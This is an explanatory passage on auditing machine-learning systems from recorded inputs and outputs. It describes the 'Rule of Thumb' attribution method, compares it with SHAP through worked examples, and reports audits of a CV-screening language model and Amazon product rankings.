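Testing real cases can also support a claim about safety. If a model makes no dangerous errors in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that its rate of dangerous errors in such cases is below about 0.1%. This result doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker, which require the attack tests and certificates described above.

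Auditors often can't run the model. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rule of Thumb* that under the EU's AI Act, authorities can access the data used to train and test high-risk systems, but normally can't try new inputs. They can access source code only in certain circumstances.

### Explaining recorded decisions

Rule of Thumb, which Rawal and colleagues introduced in August 2026, needs only a record of real inputs and the system's outputs. It never runs the system on artificial inputs, so off-distribution behaviour can't affect the explanation. The method looks for one function fⱼ per feature and a constant G such that

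C(x) ≈ F(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) for j in J)

for every subset J of the features, where C(x) is the recorded output. F leaves the sum unchanged when the output is a quantity and converts it to a probability when the output is a class. During training, the program randomly hides features and adjusts the functions to predict the output from the rest. The attribution of feature j is fⱼ(xⱼ), which measures how much knowing its value should change someone's prediction of what the system will do.

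The example of two bits that are always equal shows how this differs from SHAP. Suppose the system returns x₁, and the program includes each feature half the time and minimises squared error. For the input (1, 1), G is 1/2 and each bit gets 1/3. The estimate is 5/6 with one bit known and 7/6 with both known, but the correct output is 1 in both cases. The functions are a compromise between these two cases, so the attributions needn't add up to the prediction. The attributions would also be the same if the system returned x₂, because recorded data can't distinguish the two systems.

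Rule of Thumb can therefore assign importance to a feature that the system never received. This makes it unsuitable for proving that a lender used an applicant's sex, but it can show whether sex helps predict the lender's decisions. Rawal and colleagues used it this way on a language model that screened CVs for IT jobs. They added race, gender and political orientation to the data used for the explanation and found that all three had negligible importance, in line with an earlier study. In separate tests on models whose decisions were based on race or sex, the method ranked that feature first in more than 89% of explanations, far more often than SHAP did.

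Rawal and colleagues also repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings by The Markup, a news organisation. Without access to Amazon's system, The Markup had trained a model to imitate it and explained the imitation with SHAP. Rawal and colleagues trained several imitations with similar accuracy (69% to 72%). SHAP ranked Amazon's own brands as the most important feature for all of them, but the order of the other features varied. Rule of Thumb also ranked the brands first, and gave high importance to whether Amazon itself was the seller. That result is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that Amazon favours its own sales, since those products might also have had lower prices or faster delivery.

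The method is fast once it has fitted its functions. On a set of court cases, the first explanation took 1,160 seconds and each further one took less than a tenth of a millisecond, while SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation. The method's attributions were also slightly better than SHAP's at matching the passages that law students marked as important (0.77 against 0.74, where random guessing gives about 0.5). But the students were explaining the judgments, and the model may have reached the same answers for other reasons.

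Adding up one function per feature can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a system returns 1 when exactly one of two independent fair bits is 1. Neither bit alone helps predict the output, so Rule of Thumb gives both an importance of zero, while SHAP gives each bit 1/4 for the input (1, 0). An auditor should therefore check how well the fitted functions predict recorded decisions that weren't used to fit them. Here they would do no better than chance, so the auditor shouldn't read the zeros as evidence that the bits don't matter.
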